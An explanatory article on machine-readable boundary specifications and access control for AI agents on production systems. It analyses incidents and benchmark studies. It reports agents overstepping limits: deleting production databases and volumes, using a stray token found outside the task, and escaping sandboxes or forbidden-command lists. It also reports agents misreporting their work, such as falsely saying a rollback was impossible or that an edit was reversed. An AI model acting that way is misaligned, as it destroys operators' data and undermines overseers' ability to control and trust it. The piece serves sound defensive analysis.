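# Machine-readable specifications of system boundaries for AI agents on production infrastructure

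## What a boundary specification is

A boundary specification is a machine-readable statement of who may do what to which computer system, and when. Organisations have long written such rules, called access control, for their staff and for ordinary programs. They can now also write them for AI agents, which are language models that request an action, receive the result and then request the next one. Agents now work on live databases, cloud accounts and deployment systems. Many of the limits that an experienced engineer would observe on these systems, such as a ban on changes over Christmas, exist only on a wiki page, in a chat message or in a colleague's memory. The proposal is to write these limits in a form that software can read and apply.

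### How an agent acts on infrastructure

A language model by itself produces only text. The program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. Anthropic's *Glossary* says, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells the agent that the database server is nearly out of disk space and asks it to fix the problem. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness handles such a request, and others work in much the same way. The harness sends the model the engineer's message, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which requests one action. A call to the shell tool contains a command, a working directory and a time limit. Here the first command might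 list disk usage. The harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model may then request the deletion of a storage volume that looks unused. The cycle continues until the model returns a message for the engineer instead of a tool call. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, so an engineer who reads only the final message sees little of the work.

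The deletion succeeds only if the harness runs it with a credential that the cloud provider accepts, such as a password, key or token. Often this credential is already on the engineer's machine. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that agents on a local machine run without container isolation, and that their shell commands can reach all files, including those outside the project. The provider checks the credential and its permissions. If the credential is the engineer's, the provider's records will show the engineer's name and will not show that a model chose to make the request. NIST, the US standards body, treats sharing credentials as a breach of accountability because the system can no longer establish which person or service is attempting the transaction.

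A command that is harmless in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, can be ruinous in production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. The team can rebuild staging if an agent wrecks it, but a restored production backup lacks any data, such as new orders, that arrived after the backup was made. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents on operations work, notes that a single mis-scoped command in production can drop a database or lock an account out "with no clean undo". Engineers call the extent of such damage the blast radius, which Anthropic's guide for heads of security, *Zero risk isn't the job*, estimates as scope times severity. A staging command and a production command may differ only in a server name. Ji and colleagues recount the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a staging task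 deleted the company's production database.

### Where organisations keep their limits

Three kinds of limit matter most for this work. Data classification labels tables, columns, files or storage buckets by sensitivity. Rules for destructive operations govern actions that delete or overwrite state and that nobody can easily undo. A freeze period is a time when nobody may change certain systems, usually because a failure would do more damage then or because fewer people are available to fix it.

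Most of this exists in forms meant for people. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* is a web page that sorts AI systems into risk levels, in line with the university's data risk classification, and requires a classification before deployment. Staff can read and act on it, but a database server cannot query it. Engineers tend to learn of a freeze from a calendar entry or a chat message. The rule about deletions may be just a habit of asking the colleague who knows the database.

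NIST's guide for US federal agencies, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), observed that many enterprises have rules about who may use what, but usually not in a machine-enforceable format. That observation draws on experience in government and predates today's agents, but something similar seems to hold for the agents' vendors. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analysed vendors' terms of service and found that they restrict use by contract and leave enforcement to users and organisations, with no technical mechanism for it.

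### The four parts of a rule

The model that Hu and colleagues define, attribute-based access control, offers a way to write such limits down. An access decision in this model depends on four things:

- The **subject** makes the request. It can be a person or a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, which must act on behalf of some person or organisation.
- The **action** is what the subject wants to do, for instance read, edit, delete or execute. The guide's own word is "operation".
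- The **object** is the resource at stake, such as a file, a table or a network.
- The **environment** consists of conditions independent of subject and object, such as the time, the day of the week or the current threat level.

Subject, object and environment have attributes, each of them a name with a value (role = engineer, label = personal). Actions come from a fixed list. A policy P then maps any request to a decision:

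decision = P(subject, action, object, environment)

In the NIST model, the decision is either grant or deny. Agent harnesses commonly add a third outcome, "ask", which pauses the action until a person permits it.

The word "environment" can be ambiguous here because engineers also call production and staging "environments". Under NIST's definition, belonging to production is an attribute of the object, and the environment covers conditions such as the time. Usage varies even among researchers who follow the model. Ji and colleagues map the instructions in their benchmark to action, object and environment, with the subject fixed, and they classify the difference between a development system and a shared production one under environment.

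Older schemes take fewer inputs. An access control list uses the subject's identity, and role-based access control uses the subject's role, so neither suits a freeze. With attributes, an administrator can write the freeze as one condition on the time. With roles alone, the administrator would have to remove the deploying role from every engineer when the freeze begins and restore it when it ends, or create extra roles for the season. Hu and colleagues call the resulting large number of narrow roles "role explosion".

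An invented online shop, Fernhill, will serve as the example from here on. It sells garden tools, keeps its customers and orders in a production database on cloud volumes, and runs a staging copy. Joan Pereira heads the database team. The shop's boundary specification fits in fourteen lines:

```yaml
labels:
  production/shop-db/customers: personal

rules:
  - id: deletion-needs-approval
    subject: anyone
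    action: delete
    object: any database or volume in production
    decision: ask joan.pereira

  - id: year-end-freeze
    subject: anyone
    action: change
    object: anything in production
    environment: 2026-12-20 18:00 UTC to 2027-01-02 08:00 UTC
    decision: deny
```

The label on the customers table is an attribute that has an effect only when a rule refers to it, and neither the deletion rule nor the freeze does. The deletion rule names a person, so a reply from any other engineer is not enough. The freeze lasts twelve days and fourteen hours, and "change" has to include every action that alters state, including deletion.

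Suppose the agent from the disk-space example asks to delete a production volume on 15 December, before the freeze. Only the deletion rule matches, so the request waits for Joan's answer. On 24 December the same request matches both rules, and Fernhill needs a further rule to settle the conflict. Hu and colleagues call such a rule metapolicy. Fernhill uses the same order as Claude Code's permissions, deny before ask before allow, so the freeze prevails and Joan never receives the request. A request to delete a staging volume matches neither rule on either date, and Fernhill allows it, though a stricter organization would refuse anything that no rule permits.

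The chat message behind the second rule might have read "no changes over Christmas". Hu and colleagues distinguish natural language policy like this, which can be ambiguous, from digital policy, which compiles into something a machine can execute. To turn the message into the rule, somebody at Fernhill had to choose an hour and a time zone, exclude staging, and decide that a deletion counts as a change.

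### Advisory and enforced rules

The rules in a machine-readable file can be advisory or enforced, depending on how the file is used. Fernhill could paste the fourteen lines into AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, instruction files that the model reads at the start of a session. The rules would then be advisory, because they would work only if the model read and followed them. Fernhill could instead have a policy engine, a program outside the model, check each tool call against the same lines before the call runs. The policy engine would then enforce the rules whether or not the model followed them.

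The instruction "Never delete a production volume" is guidance when it appears in CLAUDE.md. Anthropic describes the contents of such files as "context, not enforced configuration", recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. Fernhill can also express the instruction as a deny rule in Claude Code's settings, `Bash(aws ec2 delete-volume *)`, which blocks shell commands that begin with `aws ec2 delete-volume`. According to Anthropic, the harness applies that rule, and instructions in the prompt do not change what the harness allows.

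The deny rule loses some of the sentence's meaning. The command identifies a volume by a serial number, so the rule cannot distinguish production from staging and blocks both. The rule also matches only the command's text. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against `git push`, which does not match `git -C . push`, and states in its documentation that this type of rule is not a security boundary around the program. "Enforced" therefore describes who applies a rule, not how much it covers.

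A harness can use both forms for one limit. Codex CLI confines its shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and also inserts a description of that sandbox into the model's prompt. The description helps the model avoid requests that would fail, and the sandbox blocks any it still makes. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), must enforce their own limits.

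Surveys of agent products can blur this distinction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 14 let users specify policies, 15 ask for approval at runtime and 16 let users configure the agent's scope. The count of 14 is weak evidence of enforcement, because the category ranges from formal policies to plain-language files such as CLAUDE.md, which Wang and colleagues say depend on the model's self-compliance. An enforced setting also doesn't help if it allows too much. Wang and colleagues trace the 2025 database deletion by Replit's agent to a sandbox that granted write access to production during development.

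### The case for limits outside the agent

Much of the argument for external limits comes from companies that sell tools for applying them. The argument is worth considering as a set of claims that evidence could support or refute.

One claim is that the same rule reaches every agent. Instruction files don't reliably achieve this. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it, and a developer's private CLAUDE.local.md has the same effect. An engineer at Fernhill could turn off the shop's written rules on one laptop by saving personal notes in that file. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and checks each request against a policy. AWS promises consistent enforcement however the customer built the agent, but only for actions that pass through the gateway. An agent with a shell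 and a database password on a laptop may have another route to production, so the claim depends on whether Fernhill has closed the other routes.

External rules are also supposed to be easier to review. A specification in version control has an author, a date and a history, and a colleague can object to a change before it takes effect. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a way for security and operations teams to set rules without modifying the agent's code, so the people responsible for the systems can decide what the rules are. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for more than a version history, including a record of which policies were active and which requests violated them, and a formal procedure for exceptions that expire. None of this guarantees that the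 rules are right. A reviewer can confirm that the freeze starts at 18:00 UTC, but may not notice that someone has since moved the orders table to a server the specification does not list.

The most ambitious claim is that external limits do not depend on the model's memory or judgement. Instruction files also prevent much of the forgetting, although the rules in them remain advisory. When a long session approaches the limit of what the model can process at once, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit instructions given only in the conversation, such as "don't touch production today". The CLAUDE.md file at the root of the project survives because the harness reloads it from disk.

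AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that nobody can predict a model's decisions with certainty, and that hostile text in a web page or tool result can redirect them. Since the model affects the world only through the program that runs its tool calls, AWS would treat the model as untrusted and put the check at that point. *The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock for the network company Cloudflare, similarly argues that instructions such as "do not access production" shape behaviour but don't enforce access.

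Wang and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that users cannot list in advance every permission a task will need, and that some decisions depend on meaning. Whether it is safe to delete all the .tmp files in a project depends on what the project uses them for, which no pattern of forbidden commands can express. An external rule for such a case still requires judgement from whoever writes it or, where the rule is "ask", from whoever answers. Fernhill's specification can block the deletion of a volume until Joan replies, but she still has to find out whether anything is using the volume.

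## Accidents in which agents crossed a limit

Companies have lost production data to agents that had some instruction not to touch it. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by chatting with an AI, deleted a live database during a declared freeze. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted a production volume while working on a staging task. The Replit customer and PocketOS each published an account, as did PocketOS's hosting provider. These accounts are detailed enough to examine which rule would have stopped each deletion, and at what point.

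### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent deleted the database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. The deletion happened on the ninth day, after more than 100 hours of work. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had told the agent in the chat that a "code and action freeze" was in force. The project's `replit.md` also prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show each proposed change first, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the German technology site heise. Such a file works like CLAUDE.md, so both the freeze and the rules in the file were advisory.

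Replit at that time used one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could reach the live records through the connection it needed for everyday development, without looking for a password. Lemkin had not realised this. After reporting that the database appeared empty, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a script in the project. Judging by its name, the script changes the database's tables to match the definitions in the code.

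The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He recovered the data, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature, including its effect on databases. The Stack was sceptical of the whole affair because Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also thought "production" overstated the status of a project he had started to test the tool. heise also calls the app a demo, though one with real data.

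Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Publishing the app still applies changes to table structure from development to production, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

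Fernhill's freeze rule, which denies any change to anything in production, covers this incident, but applying it would have been harder. The command `npm run db:push` does not name a database or mention deletion, so a policy engine that searched for dangerous words would have allowed it. Because production and testing shared a single database, the engine also could not have told them apart and would have had to block every write or none. Blocking every write is acceptable during a freeze, and the most reliable place to do it was the database itself. If Replit had withdrawn the agent's write permission when the freeze began, the command would have failed regardless of its text.

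Separate databases would also have saved the records, even without a freeze. They would not have enforced the freeze, because the agent also kept changing code. SaaStr says a true code freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time, and doubts that the planning mode changes that.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request that deleted the volume, including the production database, in nine seconds.

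The most important limit, that the task concerned staging only, seems to have existed only as a description of the work. The agent also had written rules, which Crane says are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The text he reproduces forbids guessing, and it forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Neither rule mentions volumes or Railway. Read literally, the second covers only git, which manages versions of code, but an engineer would have seen at once that it applied with more force to a database. Crane regards the deletion as a breach of explicit safety rules, whereas Ji and colleagues attribute it to an instruction that left its scope open. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but Crane does not specify which of them were active.

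Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him that this one could delete volumes. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or for a single project and even one environment within it. Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice of token obvious, so the two agree that Crane ended up with far more access than a domain change requires.

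Which of them is right matters because a narrower token is the obvious remedy. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but only a login designed for third-party apps offers granular permissions. A token for staging alone could not have affected the production volume. But if Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, even the narrowest project token would have had to cover production and could probably still have deleted the volume.

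Crane reports that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had cascaded through Railway's records and made those backups look unavailable. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports, citing both companies, that Railway recovered the data within days.

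Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API erased them immediately. In *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), Railway announced that the API now also waits 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups and has promised to make it clearer what each token can access.

Fernhill's rule that anyone who wants to delete a production volume must ask Joan Pereira fits this accident almost exactly, but it would have been hard to enforce with a check in the harness. The command was a general-purpose web request that identified the volume only by its serial number, so the policy engine would have had to look up the number at Railway. A rule against the delete command in Railway's own command-line tool would have missed the request. Railway's API was a better place for the check, because Railway knows which environment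 each volume belongs to and every way of reaching the volume goes through the API. However, the API treated the agent's request like one from an automated deployment script, so a rule there would have to apply to scripts too, unless Railway had some way to tell them apart from agents.

A sandbox that hid files outside the task might also have prevented the accident, because the agent needed the token before it could send the request. Abdelwahab would prefer that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on disk. That is sensible, but the server was available before the accident, and the agent bypassed it by using an older part of the API.

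Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the principles it had violated. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane presents it as an admission on the record. A model composes such an answer after the event, from the conversation so far and the question, and nothing ensures that the answer reflects what caused the deletion. Lemkin's agent similarly wrote that it had "panicked", in the same conversation in which it gave him false information about the rollback. The PocketOS list does show that the text of the rules was available to the model when Crane asked, since the model could quote it.

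### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Ji and colleagues mention further accidents involving Gemini CLI, Claude Code and other products. Vanlightly recounts the Gemini CLI case, in which the agent deleted the files of one person trying out the tool, so no production system was at risk. The loss of DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses, is a closer parallel, and its owner published a post-mortem.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes his use of Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. He put it on the same infrastructure as DataTalks.Club. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had advised against this, but Grigorev did not think two separate setups were worth the trouble and cost. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, which creates and destroys cloud resources to match a written description. The command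 `terraform plan` lists the proposed changes, and `terraform apply` makes them.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from the duplicates it was supposed to clean up. A Terraform command then deleted the network, the services and the database. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* (deepakness) reproduces Grigorev's announcement that 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards were lost, along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data within about a day.

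The limit in this case was between duplicate resources and real ones, and Grigorev seems to have been the only one in a position to tell them apart. Terraform produces a plan before it makes changes, so he had a chance to check, but he wrote that he let Claude Code run both steps instead of reviewing the plan himself. A commenter in the discussion thread that dsr12 (2026) opened, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, objected that the two steps exist so that somebody confirms the plan before it runs.

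This makes Fernhill's deletion rule less convincing here than in the PocketOS case. The rule would have paused the command and asked Grigorev for approval, but he had just passed up one chance to review the changes and might have approved them unread. A flat prohibition on deleting production databases would have been more reliable, though it would have needed a dependable way to identify them. An engine that relied on the laptop's faulty setup would have repeated the error, whereas a label attached to the database in AWS would have stayed correct. AWS could then have refused the deletion, whichever tool requested it.

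### Ordinary measures as an alternative

A simpler explanation of all three accidents is that the companies had neglected ordinary precautions. Engineers have long known that they should give each credential only the access it needs, separate test databases from live ones, and keep backups where a single deletion cannot reach them. None of this requires a new format for rules. Grigorev comes close to this view in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, where he takes responsibility for the failure and argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

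The explanation largely accounts for the damage. Replit responded by separating the databases and Railway by delaying deletions, and neither asked its customers to write a policy. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the production volume if the token in the file had been limited to staging. A recent backup outside the volume would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have saved the rental firms most of the weekend they lost.

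The freeze at Replit is the exception, because a company cannot express "no changes until further notice" by dividing its databases. With credentials alone, somebody would have to revoke the agent's access by hand and restore it when the freeze ended.

The precautions were missing for different reasons. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, and Lemkin did not know that testing and production shared a database. Grigorev knew that his two sites shared infrastructure and accepted it, so a written specification would not have helped him much. It could have helped Crane and Lemkin, but only if software had compared it with the access that Railway and Replit granted and reported the mismatch. Without that check, a file stating that staging work must not touch production would not have changed what the token could do.

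Crane concludes that providers should enforce limits through their APIs, their tokens and their handling of destructive operations. A narrow token is already a machine-readable statement of who may do what, written in the provider's format. The three accidents therefore make a good case for enforcing limits close to the data, but a much weaker one for a new common language for writing them.

### Collections of incidents

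Three accidents that became news may not be typical. The most careful wider study, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), examined 16,586 user reports from the official GitHub pages of 13 systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports concerned safety, which left 789 candidates. The lead author and two trained annotators then read these and confirmed 547 as failures during ordinary, well-intentioned use. In trial rounds, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author's labels (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.93 and 1.00).

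The three most common categories were constraint violations, destructive operations and authorisation bypasses. An incident can fall into several categories. In 134 incidents, the agent carried out a destructive operation, irreversibly deleting data, code or system files without permission. In 89, the agent lost track of the state of the work and overrode constraints from earlier in the session. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity, and found data loss in 170. More than 65 per cent arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the kind of work the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were doing.

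The 100 authorisation bypasses complicate the case for external rules, because in each one users had set a limit that failed to stop the agent. The agent got around an explicit access control, a list of forbidden commands or a sandbox boundary. One agent used a relative file path to leave its permitted directory and edited the source code of a separate project.

An incident reported in September 2025 resembles the Replit case. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited the service's configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the edit. It also added a software library without checking that it would run on the hosting platform. The library crashed production, which stayed down until the developer performed an emergency rollback.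 Making the configuration file read-only would have prevented the first failure, but no boundary rule would have caught the second, because the developer had permitted new code.

The study relies on what users chose to report, and its filter could have discarded real failures. Al Hasan and Biswas use words like "deception" only for observable output, such as a claim to have done something without evidence of it, and make no claim about the model's intent. Many of the destructive operations involved source code on a developer's own machine, so the 134 is not a count of production accidents.

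Public databases cover more kinds of AI failure in less depth. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the entry on Replit, draws on five press reports. Its summary mentions the freeze but omits the shared database, which readers need to know about to work out what would have prevented the loss. Early errors can also remain in entries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, still reports that the agent deleted all of the company's backups, although Railway held copies elsewhere.

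Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for controlling data and AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

These counts cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents worked on similar systems without an accident. If there were hundreds of millions of such sessions, 547 failures might mean that agents are very reliable, or that most users never file a report. Accidents also attract more publicity. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc, but nobody has a reason to post about an agent that gets a permission error and stops. Incident collections therefore include almost none of the rules that worked.

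## Whether agents respect limits they only read

Researchers running an experiment can set the limit, run the agent hundreds of times and count every outcome, which they can't do with a collection of incidents. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Some left the limit out of their requests to the agent, as people often do, while others wrote the limit where the agent could read it but did not enforce it.

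### Requests that leave the limit out

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues built, covers 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each task they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it by swapping phrases, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across the variants, so any change in behaviour should come from the wording. The wording varies in three respects:

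- **Intent clarity** has four levels, from a fully stated action to one that the agent has to infer.
- **Target certainty** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The same operation affects either a contained system or a shared or production one.

The agents ran in containers with approval requests switched off. A script compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent carried out the intended action on the right object and did nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent touched another object, or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed.

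How clearly the instruction identified the target had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target to 8.6% when the description was most ambiguous. Part of that fall is expected, because an agent that picks one of several candidates will usually pick the wrong one. It is more worrying that agents picked at all. At the most ambiguous level, even the most cautious agent acted in 36.4% of its runs, and the least cautious acted in 81.3%.

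Agents behaved much the same when their actions had a larger blast radius. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems, with safe success rates of 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively. An experienced engineer would be more cautious after learning that a command affects production, but these agents mostly weren't. The comparison is a fairly weak test, though, because it has only two levels of blast radius.

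Ji and colleagues' headline figure is that agents violated at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the figure is 27.0–46.3%. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with DeepSeek-v4 both violated a boundary in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. Over all runs, however, Haiku did so in 27.0% and DeepSeek in 46.3%, because Haiku acted less often. It acted in about half of its runs and stopped to ask a question in 44.5%, whereas DeepSeek acted in 83% and asked in 1.7%.

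The harness also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini, the third model in the study, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are both small models, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how often stronger models would ask.

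Newer models also propose actions outside the permitted scope more often when a request doesn't name its target. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) gave 128 development and operations tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code. When the request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so in 3% of requests. When the request described its targets by a range of ticket numbers without saying whose objects it meant, Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions in 31% of requests, and Codex did so in 75%.

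Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The agent could not have known these rules, though it could have asked, so it would be unfair to call most of this disobedience. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership, and the agent deletes a colleague's.

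### Warnings in the workspace

Limits are often written somewhere other than the request. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. In 241 of the tasks, the request looks reasonable, but a README, code comment or configuration file shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe, and the agent has to notice the warning and work out what it implies. On average, the models committed a harmful violation in 82.5% of these runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 63.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 66.5%.

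Another 186 tasks offer a choice between a safe method and a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a targeted change would do, with no warning or attacker involved. The average violation rate on these was 68.3%. The remaining 289 tasks hide malicious instructions in project files, and their average was 70.1%. Across all the tasks, Opus 4.6 again did best, with a violation rate of 54.7%.

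These rates do not estimate what happens in ordinary work, because every task contains a hazard by design and the rates exclude runs in which the model failed at the task or refused it needlessly. The scoring also leans towards finding violations, since a second language model could add violations that the fixed rules had missed but could not remove any they had found. The harness probably does not explain the result. When Hu, Tang and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks in three different harnesses, the average stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

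The 241 tasks with warnings are the most relevant to a team like Fernhill's. An engineer would expect a colleague to notice a limit such as a comment in a configuration file that identifies a database as production. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the risk and stopped only after it had done the damage.

### Stating the scope in the request

The easiest remedy is to put the limit next to the task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing it. They gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that held rubbish, project files and the only copy of the production credentials. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except that one included a block of text headed "Scope of consent". Removing that block raised the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1%.

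The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports this figure as a result for Claude Code, as Qu and colleagues do in their own abstract. But Claude Code was only the harness, and the model was GLM-4.6, which Anthropic did not make. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness also rose, from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, but a stated scope did not bring every model's rate to zero.

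The general effect may also be smaller than the first figure. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the prompt style, folder contents and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A repeat of one condition without the block, using MiniMax-M2.7, gave a rate of 6.6%, compared with 21.1% in the first run.

Qu and colleagues regard the consent block as a flaw in benchmark design because it lets an agent check its actions against the text instead of inferring the boundary itself. For anyone who wants an agent to stay within a boundary, that is a reason to write it down. The choice of harness made a bigger difference, however. Across all 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

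Yang and colleagues report the best result for stated scope, in their tests of newer models. They ended each of their 128 requests with a statement limiting the action to a particular environment, owner and software component. For one clean-up task, the agent could delete only artifacts in the development area that belonged to the user alex and the auth component. Without the statement, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of the 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. With it, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 reruns, so the permission checkers running in all three products had none to block.

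A limit that removes ambiguity can evidently also help an agent do its work. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for an unrelated reason.

Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. A real user would have to know that ownership matters before mentioning it. Yang and colleagues did not test partial statements, but they cite an experiment in which other researchers clarified only the environment. Agents in that experiment still changed the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything. The staging-only limit at PocketOS was also partial, because it did not identify which volumes belonged to staging.

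### Instruction files and harmless conventions

Somebody has to write a new scope statement for each task. A rule in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md avoids this by covering every task, but it competes for the model's attention with everything else in the session. Most of the careful experiments on such files use a rule with no safety content, because a script can reliably check whether the agent followed it.

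*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 16,050 functions. In the main project, none of 524 functions carried the comment without an instruction file. With a typical file, 67.7% did, so the agent still ignored the instruction about a third of the time.

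McMillan then varied the file itself. Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines and 64.0% with one of 500. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom, or adding more files, made no detectable difference. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule also made no detectable difference, with compliance at 64.1% with that file and 63.7% without it. These results do not support Anthropic's advice to keep files short, at least for a single simple rule. Compliance might be different with a long file containing hundreds of rules that all apply at once.

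Compliance depended more on the task than on the file. It was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Within sessions, the odds that a function carried the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and its shape differed from task to task, so it needs replication.

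A rule's wording also affects whether agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a similar rule in the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. They counted a session as compliant only if every new or changed function had the required comment. The table shows the percentage of compliant sessions. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in Qwen Code.

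| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Order with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Condition ("If you add …") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add … without …") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

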